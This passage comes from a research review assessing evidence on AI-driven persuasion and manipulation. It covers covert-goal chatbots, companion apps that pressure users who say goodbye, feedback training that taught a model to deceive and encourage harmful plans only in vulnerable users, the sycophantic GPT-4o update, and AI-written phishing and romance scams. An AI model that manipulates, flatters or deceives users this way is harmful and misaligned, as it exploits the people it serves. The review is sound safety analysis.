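Real attackers will often be wrong about their targets. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested the effect of such mistakes in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each person saw six short appeals from cancer charities and could share a 10-cent bonus among them. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone quite different. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might see an appeal written for a young, secular, left-wing woman.

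In the first experiment, well-matched appeals raised no more money than generic ones, and mismatched appeals raised less. In the second, matched appeals raised 13.7% of the bonus, generic ones 11.1% and mismatched ones 11.0%. Tailoring therefore helped only in the second experiment, where it added about a quarter of a cent per appeal.

Matching helped only in the second experiment. Better AI tailoring cannot explain this, because both experiments used the same AI-written appeals. The human-written appeals in the first experiment came from writers trained in behavioural science, who wrote for all sorts of people, while those in the second came from ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves. That may have improved the human tailoring, but matching did not clearly help human-written appeals more than AI-written ones, and the difference between the experiments could be due to chance.

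In both experiments, people rated mismatched AI-written appeals as less persuasive than generic ones, and matched appeals as no more persuasive than generic ones. In the second experiment, the average ratings out of 7 were 4.55 for mismatched appeals, 4.94 for generic and 4.93 for matched. People did not rate mismatched appeals by human writers lower in this way, perhaps because the AI relied more heavily on its instructions about the audience than the human writers did.

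Suppose a tailored message gains G over a generic one when the attacker is right about the person and loses L when the attacker is wrong. Tailoring then pays on average only if:

chance of being right > L / (G + L)

If a right guess gains the attacker as much as a wrong one loses, the attacker must be right more than half the time for tailoring to help. The detector in the previous section was right about only 17% of the people it flagged, so the gain would have to be nearly five times the loss. Caffier and colleagues' mismatched appeals were wrong about almost everything, and an ordinary mistake would probably weaken a message less. But a message about a drinking problem could do worse than fail if it went to a man who has never had one, because he might ask who sent it and why.

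### Are demographics the wrong material?

One plausible way to reconcile these results is Teeny and Matz's argument, described in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), that tailoring to a characteristic should work only if the person cares about it. A 52-year-old man, for example, may not have his age or gender in mind when he forms an opinion on housing policy. If they are right, tailoring to age and gender should have little effect, and an AI system should do better with personality, moral values or whatever motivates the person.

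The adverts matched to personality fit this idea, but the large 2025 study fits it less well. One of its methods gave the model each person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. Those reasons are much closer to a motive than a date of birth is, yet they added less than a point. This may be because people give their reasons during the conversation anyway, so the model gained little by having them early.

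Yazan and colleagues also describe a mistake that could make tailoring look more effective than it is. In three experiments by Lin and colleagues, personalisation appeared to be the chatbots' most effective tactic, but every participant had received personalised answers, so there was no comparison group. When Lin and colleagues included a group without personalisation in a fourth experiment, they found no significant difference.

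Yazan's team ran their own test with 407 people in Britain. Participants read about an invented city whose experts wanted to set money aside for the risks of a flood barrier, and then talked to an assistant that argued the experts were exaggerating. Some assistants explained their points through the person's job, studies or hobbies, but their arguments were otherwise identical. The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Referring to people's backgrounds made an assistant about 7 points less effective on a 100-point scale, and a warm tone with praise and emojis reduced the effect by a similar amount. An assistant with both features did about as well as the plain one.

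People's decisions differed less between versions of the assistant. Of those who had first approved the experts' budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, whichever version they had. This is a large effect for an assistant that simply supplied counterarguments, though the city was invented and participants had nothing to lose.

The experiment is a better test of clumsy tailoring than of tailoring to a person's motives. The assistant announced that it was tailoring its explanation, with a sentence such as "Let me explain it based on your background in" nursing, and an analogy from nursing gives a nurse no extra reason to doubt a flood budget. A competent attacker would choose a different argument that appealed to something the person wanted or feared, without announcing that it was tailored.

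In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had a thousand people discuss a controversial topic with an assistant that was either extroverted or introverted and argued either for or against. People trusted the assistant more, and found it more persuasive, when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality had little effect, and introverts rated the introverted assistant as less trustworthy and less competent. This weakens the case that tailoring to personality makes a message more persuasive, though matching a speaker's personality is different from tailoring the content of an argument. The result for shared opinions is of limited use to an attacker, who would be trying to bring people to an opinion they don't yet share.

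### Memory and live signals

A chatbot that talks to someone every day can collect much more information about them than a profile contains. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version kept a memory of earlier conversations. Another received a summary of a long survey about the person's life, personality and habits. A third started with no information about the person and kept no memory between conversations.

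People noticed the difference, but their closeness to the chatbot grew at about the same rate in all three groups over the five days. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the one without a memory, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The version with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on that day, so its instructions to personalise must have put people off. The gap had narrowed by the fifth day.

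For the employee in scenario C, this suggests that the habit of talking every evening matters more than how much the chatbot remembers. But five days is short compared with months of loneliness, and the chatbot was trying to give useful advice, with no hidden aim. Memory may also help an attacker collect personal details. People revealed more as the days went on, and the number of personal details they shared rose somewhat faster with the chatbot that remembered, although they did not report being more open.

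Another possibility is that an AI system gains more from knowing how someone is reacting in the moment than from knowing who they are. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with a chatbot that opposed their opinions while wearing virtual reality headsets. In some conversations, the headset secretly passed their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot, which was told to infer their state and adapt its tone. Before they knew about this, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across the whole study, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

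These differences are large, but the study can't show that the signals caused them. When the chatbot didn't get the signals, it also didn't get the instructions about adapting to them. When it had both, it asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might be more persuasive regardless of people's heartbeats. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with a recording of someone else's heartbeat would show whether the signals matter. The study had 24 participants, so the size of any benefit is also very uncertain.

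### Illness and intimate history

The experiments that directly tested tailoring used facts such as age, politics, religiosity, jobs, hobbies and personality, along with people's reasons for a political opinion. The messages were meant to sell a phone, raise a few cents for charity or change someone's view of a policy. None of the experiments tailored a message to a known addiction, a history of depression, a bereavement or a secret to get the person to do something they would otherwise have refused.

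We therefore can't infer much about the operator in scenario B from the small gains that come from tailoring messages to demographics. In Conklin's work with smokers, photographs of the places where they smoked set off more craving than standard pictures did. Such photographs work through what the smoker has learned rather than through argument. An appeal to the employee's grief in scenario C might also move her far more than a reference to her job. Or it might frighten her, since she would want to know why a chatbot had brought up her mother's death while asking for a file.

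The closest anyone came to testing messages tailored to a person's emotional triggers was a trial by Akbulut and colleagues. Nearly a thousand people filled in an intake survey about events in their lives, and a chatbot used their answers to help them get on better with their friends and families.

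## Emotional pressure from chatbots

The employee in scenario C talks to her chatbot every evening, so it could pressure her without first finding an unusual trigger. Most people respond to guilt, pity or the fear of missing out. Researchers have measured how often chatbots use such tactics and how people react within a single conversation, but they know much less about what happens over months of use.

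### Chatbots with a covert goal

The largest experiments are the nine by Akbulut and colleagues, who tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants talked to the model about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as making people favour the riskier of two funds. For one group, they told it to use manipulative tactics, and for a second, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A third group read a set of cards instead, which were also one-sided, so the experiments measure what a conversation adds to slanted text.

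A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the chatbot had only a covert goal. Yet the two versions had similar effects in these conversations. Both changed more people's beliefs than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but neither clearly increased donations.

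The instruction to manipulate did make the model better at strengthening people's existing views about investments and at reversing their views about supplements, so the policy result doesn't prove that manipulative tactics are useless. On supplements, the model with only a covert goal did no better than the cards, and was worse at strengthening beliefs. Participants found the model repetitive on that topic, and the cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually convincing.

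Akbulut and colleagues also checked which tactics were correlated with changes in people's beliefs or behaviour. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned other people or made participants doubt their environment. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the differences. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is. The researchers also tested many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance. Randomly assigning one tactic to each conversation would give a clearer answer.

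A smaller experiment also suggests that a covert goal matters more than a list of tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people talked with GPT-4o about imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a quarrel between friends. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, and people rated all four before and after the conversation.

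| Assistant | Moved to a harmful option, financial problems | Moved to a harmful option, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Covert goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Covert goal and a list of manipulation tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The first financial figure is 35.8% in the paper's abstract, but the gap is large either way. Some of the gap probably reflects the loss of good advice, because the neutral assistant often helped people find the best option. The assistant with the list mostly chose pleasant tactics. On emotional problems, it tried to make people feel good in 45.8% of its replies and used guilt in only 5.1%. Fewer than one in ten people who discussed emotional problems with a manipulative assistant mentioned suspecting a hidden motive, though the researchers didn't ask about this directly.

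The participants had nothing at stake, and Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental health condition. The employee would be deciding about her own life and job, which could make her more careful, but her loneliness could make her easier to influence than the healthy volunteers.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) used questions that people might really ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. Some of the 1,035 participants talked to an assistant with a harmful hidden incentive, such as making them more dependent on it. Their odds of moving towards the belief that served the incentive were about twice as high as those of participants whose assistant had no such incentive. Beliefs moved by an average of nearly 16 points on a 100-point scale, but this figure overstates how well the assistants steered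 people, because it counts movement in either direction and includes people whose assistant had no hidden incentive.

The danger of such conversations is hard to judge from a transcript. Shen and colleagues applied several existing tests for manipulative language to the same conversations, and almost none of the scores were related to how far people's beliefs moved. Language models asked to predict the belief change directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Adding a profile of the person made little difference to most models' predictions, which fits the small average benefit of tailoring.

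Some of the movement towards the chatbot's goal in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, the experiment on live warnings, may have happened without any manipulation. The researchers offered people topics on which their first belief and confidence ratings were low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. The experiment had no group with a neutral chatbot to measure this effect. The 12-point benefit of the warnings is more reliable because the researchers chose topics the same way for both groups. Even with warnings on the screen, people confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than one in twenty of their messages.

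Most of these studies measured beliefs straight after the conversation. An exception is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), in which 53 people discussed moral dilemmas with a chatbot that tried to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. Their judgements moved by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the change was larger two weeks later. This is surprising because the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments faded with time. The conversations did not change how severely people wanted to punish wrongdoing, even though that is a closely related judgement.

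### When users say goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai let users talk to an artificial friend or partner. Many earn more from advertising, subscriptions or extra features when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

Across three sets of real chatbot conversations, the share in which users said goodbye ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users are the most likely to give an app the chance to pressure them as they leave.

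For the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies to the goodbyes. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of these replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the companion would suffer or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

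The audit shows that these replies are common, but it doesn't show that companies planned them. PolyBuzz and Character.ai offer millions of characters, many written by users, and a character written as a jealous lover may behave like one. A model trained on fiction and online chat could also learn to be clingy without anyone intending it. Flourish at least shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressuring them to stay.

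De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time, in seconds | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
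|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The hint worked best and caused no detectable backlash. It made people curious, whereas the more forceful replies made them angry, and some wrote back only to object. Guilt did not explain any of the increases. Of the people who sent another message after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

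The relative increases are large, but even the most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half. The neutral reply also ended the conversation with a goodbye, while the hint invited a response. An honest question might have kept people nearly as long, so it is hard to know how much of the effect came from manipulation.

Unlike the people in these experiments, the employee has a relationship with the chatbot, so a plea that irritates a stranger might move her. She would also find it harder to carry out a threat to leave. But getting someone to send four more messages is much easier than getting her to copy a file.

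### How targeting can arise without an attacker

A chatbot can learn to pressure vulnerable people even if nobody wants it to. Companies train models partly on human ratings, and some use ratings from users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what training on user feedback can lead to. It used simulated users because such an experiment on real people could do serious harm.

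The starting model already had safety training and almost always gave responsible advice. In one setting, it acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. By chance, some of its replies were slightly more encouraging than others, and certain simulated users gave the more encouraging ones a thumbs-up. Training then made similar replies more likely, so the next round contained more encouragement, and the most encouraging replies again won approval. After a few rounds, the model openly supported harmful plans.

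More worryingly, when only some users rewarded encouragement and the others preferred good advice, the model learned to use background information in the conversation to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the first group and continued to advise the second responsibly. This happened even when just 2% of users rewarded the harmful replies.

A simple calculation shows why a small minority can be enough. Suppose a share q of users rewards harmful encouragement. The model recognises a share s of them, and mistakes a share f of the other users for them. Encouragement gains an amount a of approval from the first group and loses an amount b from the second. Encouraging everyone who looks receptive then raises total approval if:

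q × s × a > (1 − q) × f × b

When q is 2% and the gain and loss are the same size, encouragement loses approval overall if the model cannot tell users apart, because s and f are then equal. If the model recognises 90% of the receptive users, encouragement gains approval overall as long as it mistakes fewer than about 1.8% of the other users for receptive ones. The depression detectors in the section on finding triggers fall far short of that standard. But a chatbot only has to learn which messages tend to come before a thumbs-up, which doesn't require diagnosing anyone, and it can give ordinary advice whenever the signs are unclear.

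The simulation made receptive users unusually easy to identify. Their backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent. Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on this particular difference, but the model still needed some clue to tell the two groups apart.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a travel-booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of the trip instead. When only 2% of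 users were receptive, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

These experiments show how targeting can develop, but not how often it does in real products. The main model was Llama-3-8B, which was small even in 2024, and the same kind of model simulated most of the users. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour. But real companies combine user ratings with many other signals, and the conversations in the study lasted only one or two exchanges. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show whether a real person would have acted on the encouragement.

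Some evidence comes from studies of real people. In 2023, researchers working with the companion app Chai reported that training chatbots to keep users talking raised average conversation length by up to 70%. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that ordinary training on human approval made a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right, without making it more accurate. Neither team checked whether the models targeted vulnerable users.

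### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

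OpenAI's explanation resembles the first part of the simulation. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. In small trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

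The episode confirms that user approval can push a widely used product in a harmful direction. Nobody has shown that the updated model singled out vulnerable people, so it is not an example of targeting. The model flattered users in general, which is why they noticed so quickly. A model that did this to only 2% of its users would attract far fewer complaints.

Later experiments found that sycophancy affects what people intend to do. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They then had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more balanced one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, so a company that measures satisfaction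 would rate it higher even though it gave worse advice.

People who are already upset may get the least reliable answers. In 2025, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer. The warmer models made more factual errors and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness. That would be dangerous for the employee even without an attacker, since a companion trained for warmth might agree with her when she says nobody else cares about her.

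In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported on about 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models. In roughly one conversation in 1,300, they saw a severe risk that the chatbot would distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming an unfounded suspicion. Users tended to rate conversations with such risks more favourably than others. This suggests that the incentive Williams and colleagues simulated also exists with real users, although the researchers could not see what most users did afterwards.

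### Months of use

Some people clearly become attached to chatbots. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature in 2023, some users reported reactions like grief. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored access within days. But attachment is not necessarily harmful, and people who complain are not typical users, so randomised trials are a better guide to whether chatbots harm the people who use them.

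In one of the largest studies, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Voice at first seemed to lead to less loneliness and dependence than text, but this advantage shrank among the heaviest users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but also tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot.

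People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is the trial's best-known finding, but chatbot use was not randomised. Participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a review of how people respond to chatbots, those who began with more trust in the chatbot or found it more socially attractive were also more likely to become dependent. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one.

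*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did have such a group. The 183 participants either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. On average, the companion had no clear effect on their social lives or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against companions being addictive for everyone, but the volunteers had not sought out a companion, and most were probably less isolated than the employee.

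Kirk and colleagues ran larger trials in Britain, with more than 3,500 people, and varied how strongly a model encouraged people to form a relationship with it. Moderate friendliness made people feel more attached than either coldness or extreme intimacy. After a month, emotional conversations had not detectably improved people's psychological health, although some people still wanted to continue. This wish could give an attacker some leverage, but the trials did not test whether people would make sacrifices to keep their companion.

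Longer studies follow people who already use companions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, but only 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. The study's statistical correction for dropouts depends on assumptions about why they left. The researchers also could not randomly assign people to keep using the app, so a breakup or a move to a new city could have both reduced someone's contact with friends and increased their use of the companion.

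Users' accounts suggest that emotional distress can both lead to chatbot use and result from it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbot users, people described repeatedly seeking reassurance from the chatbot until they depended on it. One participant was sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else to talk to. This person was already lonely before using the chatbot, and using it became a reminder of that loneliness.

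### Distress, delusions and lawsuits

Many people in distress use chatbots, according to OpenAI's estimates. In addition to the figure for possible suicidal planning mentioned earlier, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users (about 560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% (about 1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

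These figures cannot show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in danger. The estimates depend on software that looks for rare signs in text, and OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. Still, the figures show that how a chatbot treats people in crisis matters, even if it never causes one.

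In a 2025 case report, Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot had encouraged the idea and assured her that she wasn't crazy. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered with treatment but later relapsed after stopping her antipsychotic medication, restarting the stimulants and continuing to use chatbots heavily. Because several possible causes were present at once, nobody can tell how much the chatbot contributed.

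In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot character. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had fostered his dependence on it and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed that November, some over suicides and others over delusions. A complaint sets out one side's allegations, and the excerpts either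 side quotes may not be typical of the whole conversation.

Case reports like these cannot show whether the chatbot caused the harm. People who are already in distress may turn to chatbots more. Heavy use can also be an early symptom of the illness it appears to cause, since someone becoming manic may sleep little and write to a chatbot all night. And doctors, lawyers and journalists hear mainly about the cases that end badly. In a 2024 study by Maples and colleagues, 30 of about 1,000 students who used Replika said that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Those accounts cannot establish cause either, because nobody knows what the students would have done without Replika.

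ChatGPT's large user base also makes it hard to tell how many suicides chatbots cause. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. This estimate is rough because its users differ from the world's population in age and other ways. Dozens of deaths after long conversations with a chatbot could therefore be coincidental, but chatbots could also be causing many more deaths that nobody has linked to them.

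Transcripts are better evidence than timing alone. If a chatbot urged someone to hide their distress from their family, that was dangerous whether or not it changed the outcome, and the company can fix it without proof that it caused harm. To estimate how many people chatbots harm, researchers need to compare similar people with different exposure. Character.AI made one such comparison possible when it stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. If its companions were harming many teenagers, the health of users just under 18 should have improved relative to users just over 18, unless the younger users moved to another app.

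## From a disturbed state to an act the attacker wants

A craving for alcohol makes a person want a drink, but it doesn't make him want to approve an access request. Nor does sadness make anyone want to copy a file. Many threat scenarios don't explain how the emotion would lead to the act, and assume that a sufficiently disturbed person will do whatever the attacker wants.

How much it helps an attacker to upset an operator depends on the attacker's aim. If the aim is to disable the operator, a relapse, a panic attack or a week in bed can be enough. An attacker who wants him to be careless needs him to be at work and to make a mistake the attacker can use. Getting him to do something specific, such as signing a document or sending a file, is harder still, because only one of the many things an upset person might do will help.

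### Absent or careless

If the operator in scenario B drinks, he may well do his job badly the next day. In 2018, Gunn and colleagues pooled 19 studies of hangovers and found that hungover people remembered less well, reacted more slowly and scored about half a standard deviation lower on sustained attention. But organisations already cope with flu, holidays and resignations, so disabling one person helps an attacker mainly when nobody else can do the job.

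A 2010 meta-analysis by Lim and Dinges found that going without sleep caused many more lapses on simple, monotonous tasks (about 0.8 standard deviations) but had little effect on reasoning. So a tired operator watching for an alarm is a better target than a tired reviewer weighing an argument. The effect of lost sleep also appears in real work. In 2004, Landrigan and colleagues reported that junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious medical errors on a schedule with very long shifts than on one with shorter shifts.

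Craving and stress are distracting too. In 2010, Sayette, Schooler and Reichle found that smokers who craved a cigarette while reading *War and Peace* were more likely to let their minds wander, and less likely to notice that they had. Those smokers had also gone without nicotine, so withdrawal may explain some of this. Starcke and Brand's 2016 meta-analysis found that stress led people to make riskier and less advantageous choices, but the effect was small (d = 0.17).

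Time pressure may be more useful to an attacker, who can create a deadline without knowing anything about a person's past. In *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, an experiment published in 2025, people who had to hurry scored 1.70 on a measure of how well they told fraud from genuine offers, while those with no time pressure scored 2.49. Someone equally inclined to answer "fraud" or "genuine" would be wrong about 20% of the time with the first score and 11% with the second.

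A distracted reviewer might approve a request he would normally refuse, but he might also leave it until tomorrow or refuse it to avoid reading it. His carelessness reliably helps the attacker only if approval is the easiest option, which is another reason for an employer to make refusal the default.

### Strong feelings and fraud

Fraudsters need their target to do something specific, usually pay, and they often try to excite or alarm people first. *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (Kircanski, Notthoff et al., 2017) tested whether this helps them. In the study, 231 adults played a rigged computer game for money. Some players lost a large sum and then gradually won money to the sound of applause. Others won a large sum and then gradually lost money to the sound of booing. A third group won or lost very little. After each of eight rounds,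 everyone saw an advert that US regulators had judged misleading.

Excited and angry players said they were more likely to buy the products than calm players did, but they did not find the adverts more believable. Strong feelings may therefore make people more willing to act without changing what they think is true.

This result covers only the players whose feelings changed as intended, just over half of those in the two emotional groups. Excluding the others loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who get worked up over a game may also be keener shoppers. The researchers also asked what people would buy if cost were no object, which is much weaker evidence than an actual purchase. The advert appeared straight after the game, so the experiment does not suggest that an aroused person will do what an attacker wants without being asked.

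*Positive Arousal Increases Individuals' Preferences for Risk* reports that people chose a gamble more often, and took longer to decide, when an arousing picture appeared beside it. The picture was a contextual prime, a method that deserves caution because so many priming studies have failed to replicate. Fear, as noted earlier, tends to make people less willing to take risks.

Emotional difficulties may not distinguish victims from other people. In a survey of university students, *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* found that those who had lost money to phone or online fraud were more gullible and less concerned with finding out the truth. Trouble regulating emotions was not independently associated with having been defrauded. The victims answered after the fraud, which may have changed how they saw themselves.

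### Phishing emails written by AI

Phishing messages try to trick people into clicking a link or revealing information. Phishing trials are useful here because they count how often people perform a specific act that the sender chose in advance.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people. The link in a generic email was clicked by 12% of recipients, compared with 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient and 54% for emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. With some human help, the AI system got 56%. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates could be some 20 percentage points higher or lower, but the trial suggests that targeted phishing no longer requires a skilled person.

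Other trials found much lower rates. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), researchers sent 268 AI-written emails to older people, and 12 succeeded (4.5%). In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies over a year. Success rates ranged from 0% to 36% depending on the email.

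Emails that relied on fear alone did poorly. Three of the four succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the fourth succeeded 6.2% of the time. The most successful email looked like a routine notification from a work tool, though only 2 of the 30 groups of employees received it. Tóth and colleagues did not vary the emotion while keeping the rest of the email the same, so these figures don't isolate the effect of fear. They do suggest that an ordinary-looking email can be more effective than an upsetting one.

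Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that used up to four levels of personal information, from the name of the workplace to a colleague and a shared project. Each added level raised the odds of intending to click by 28%, so going from the lowest level to the highest would roughly double the odds, turning a 10% chance into about 19%. But vague or mistaken details made people suspicious.

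That benefit is larger than the tiny gains from tailoring political arguments. A likely reason is that the details made the sender look genuine, whereas knowing a voter's age doesn't improve an argument about housing. The workers had supplied the details themselves and knew that every email was fake, so the study only measured what they thought they would do.

None of these emails relied on a craving or a painful memory. But a click takes a second and seems harmless, so it is much easier to get someone to click than to do something they know is wrong.

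### Romance scams run by AI

Romance scammers spend weeks building an attachment before they ask for anything, so they come closer to scenario C. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 volunteers text with two partners every day for a week. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI system instructed to deny it. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI system persuaded 46% of them, compared with 18% for the human partners. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI system and sent it most of their messages.

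The trial was so small that the gap amounts to about six volunteers. The human partners had only six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The requests also differed, since the AI system recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app. The trial is still good evidence that an AI system can build enough trust in a week to get a stranger to do a small favour. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI system could get someone to send savings to a stranger or break an employer's rules.

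Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficked and forced to do it. They said they dropped targets who had little money, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts, and concentrated on people who seemed lonely and trusting. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* cites an experiment with fictitious online profiles in which scammers preferred to engage with an older widow. So scammers do look for vulnerable people, but they can pick whoever turns out to be vulnerable, which an attacker with a single target cannot do.

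All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that AI was part of their daily work. But the operations handed the final stage, when the victim pays, to their most skilled human staff, which insiders considered too important to leave to AI. This practice may change as AI systems improve, but it suggests that professional manipulators also think getting a victim who trusts them to pay is the hardest step.

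### What convicted spies had in common

Spies provide evidence about people who did take the serious step of betraying an employer. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) examined 209 Americans involved in espionage-related offences, mostly using public sources.

| Circumstance before the spying began | Share of the 209 |
|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 33% |
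| Marital problems | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 9% |
| Financial crisis that seemed to set off the spying | 8% |
| Conflict at work or with another person that seemed to set it off | 8% |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 3% |

These shares are probably too low, because newspapers and court records often omit private troubles. The list has no entry for addiction or loneliness. Disgruntlement was the main motive for 17% of those who began before 1980, 7% in the 1980s and 15% since 1990.

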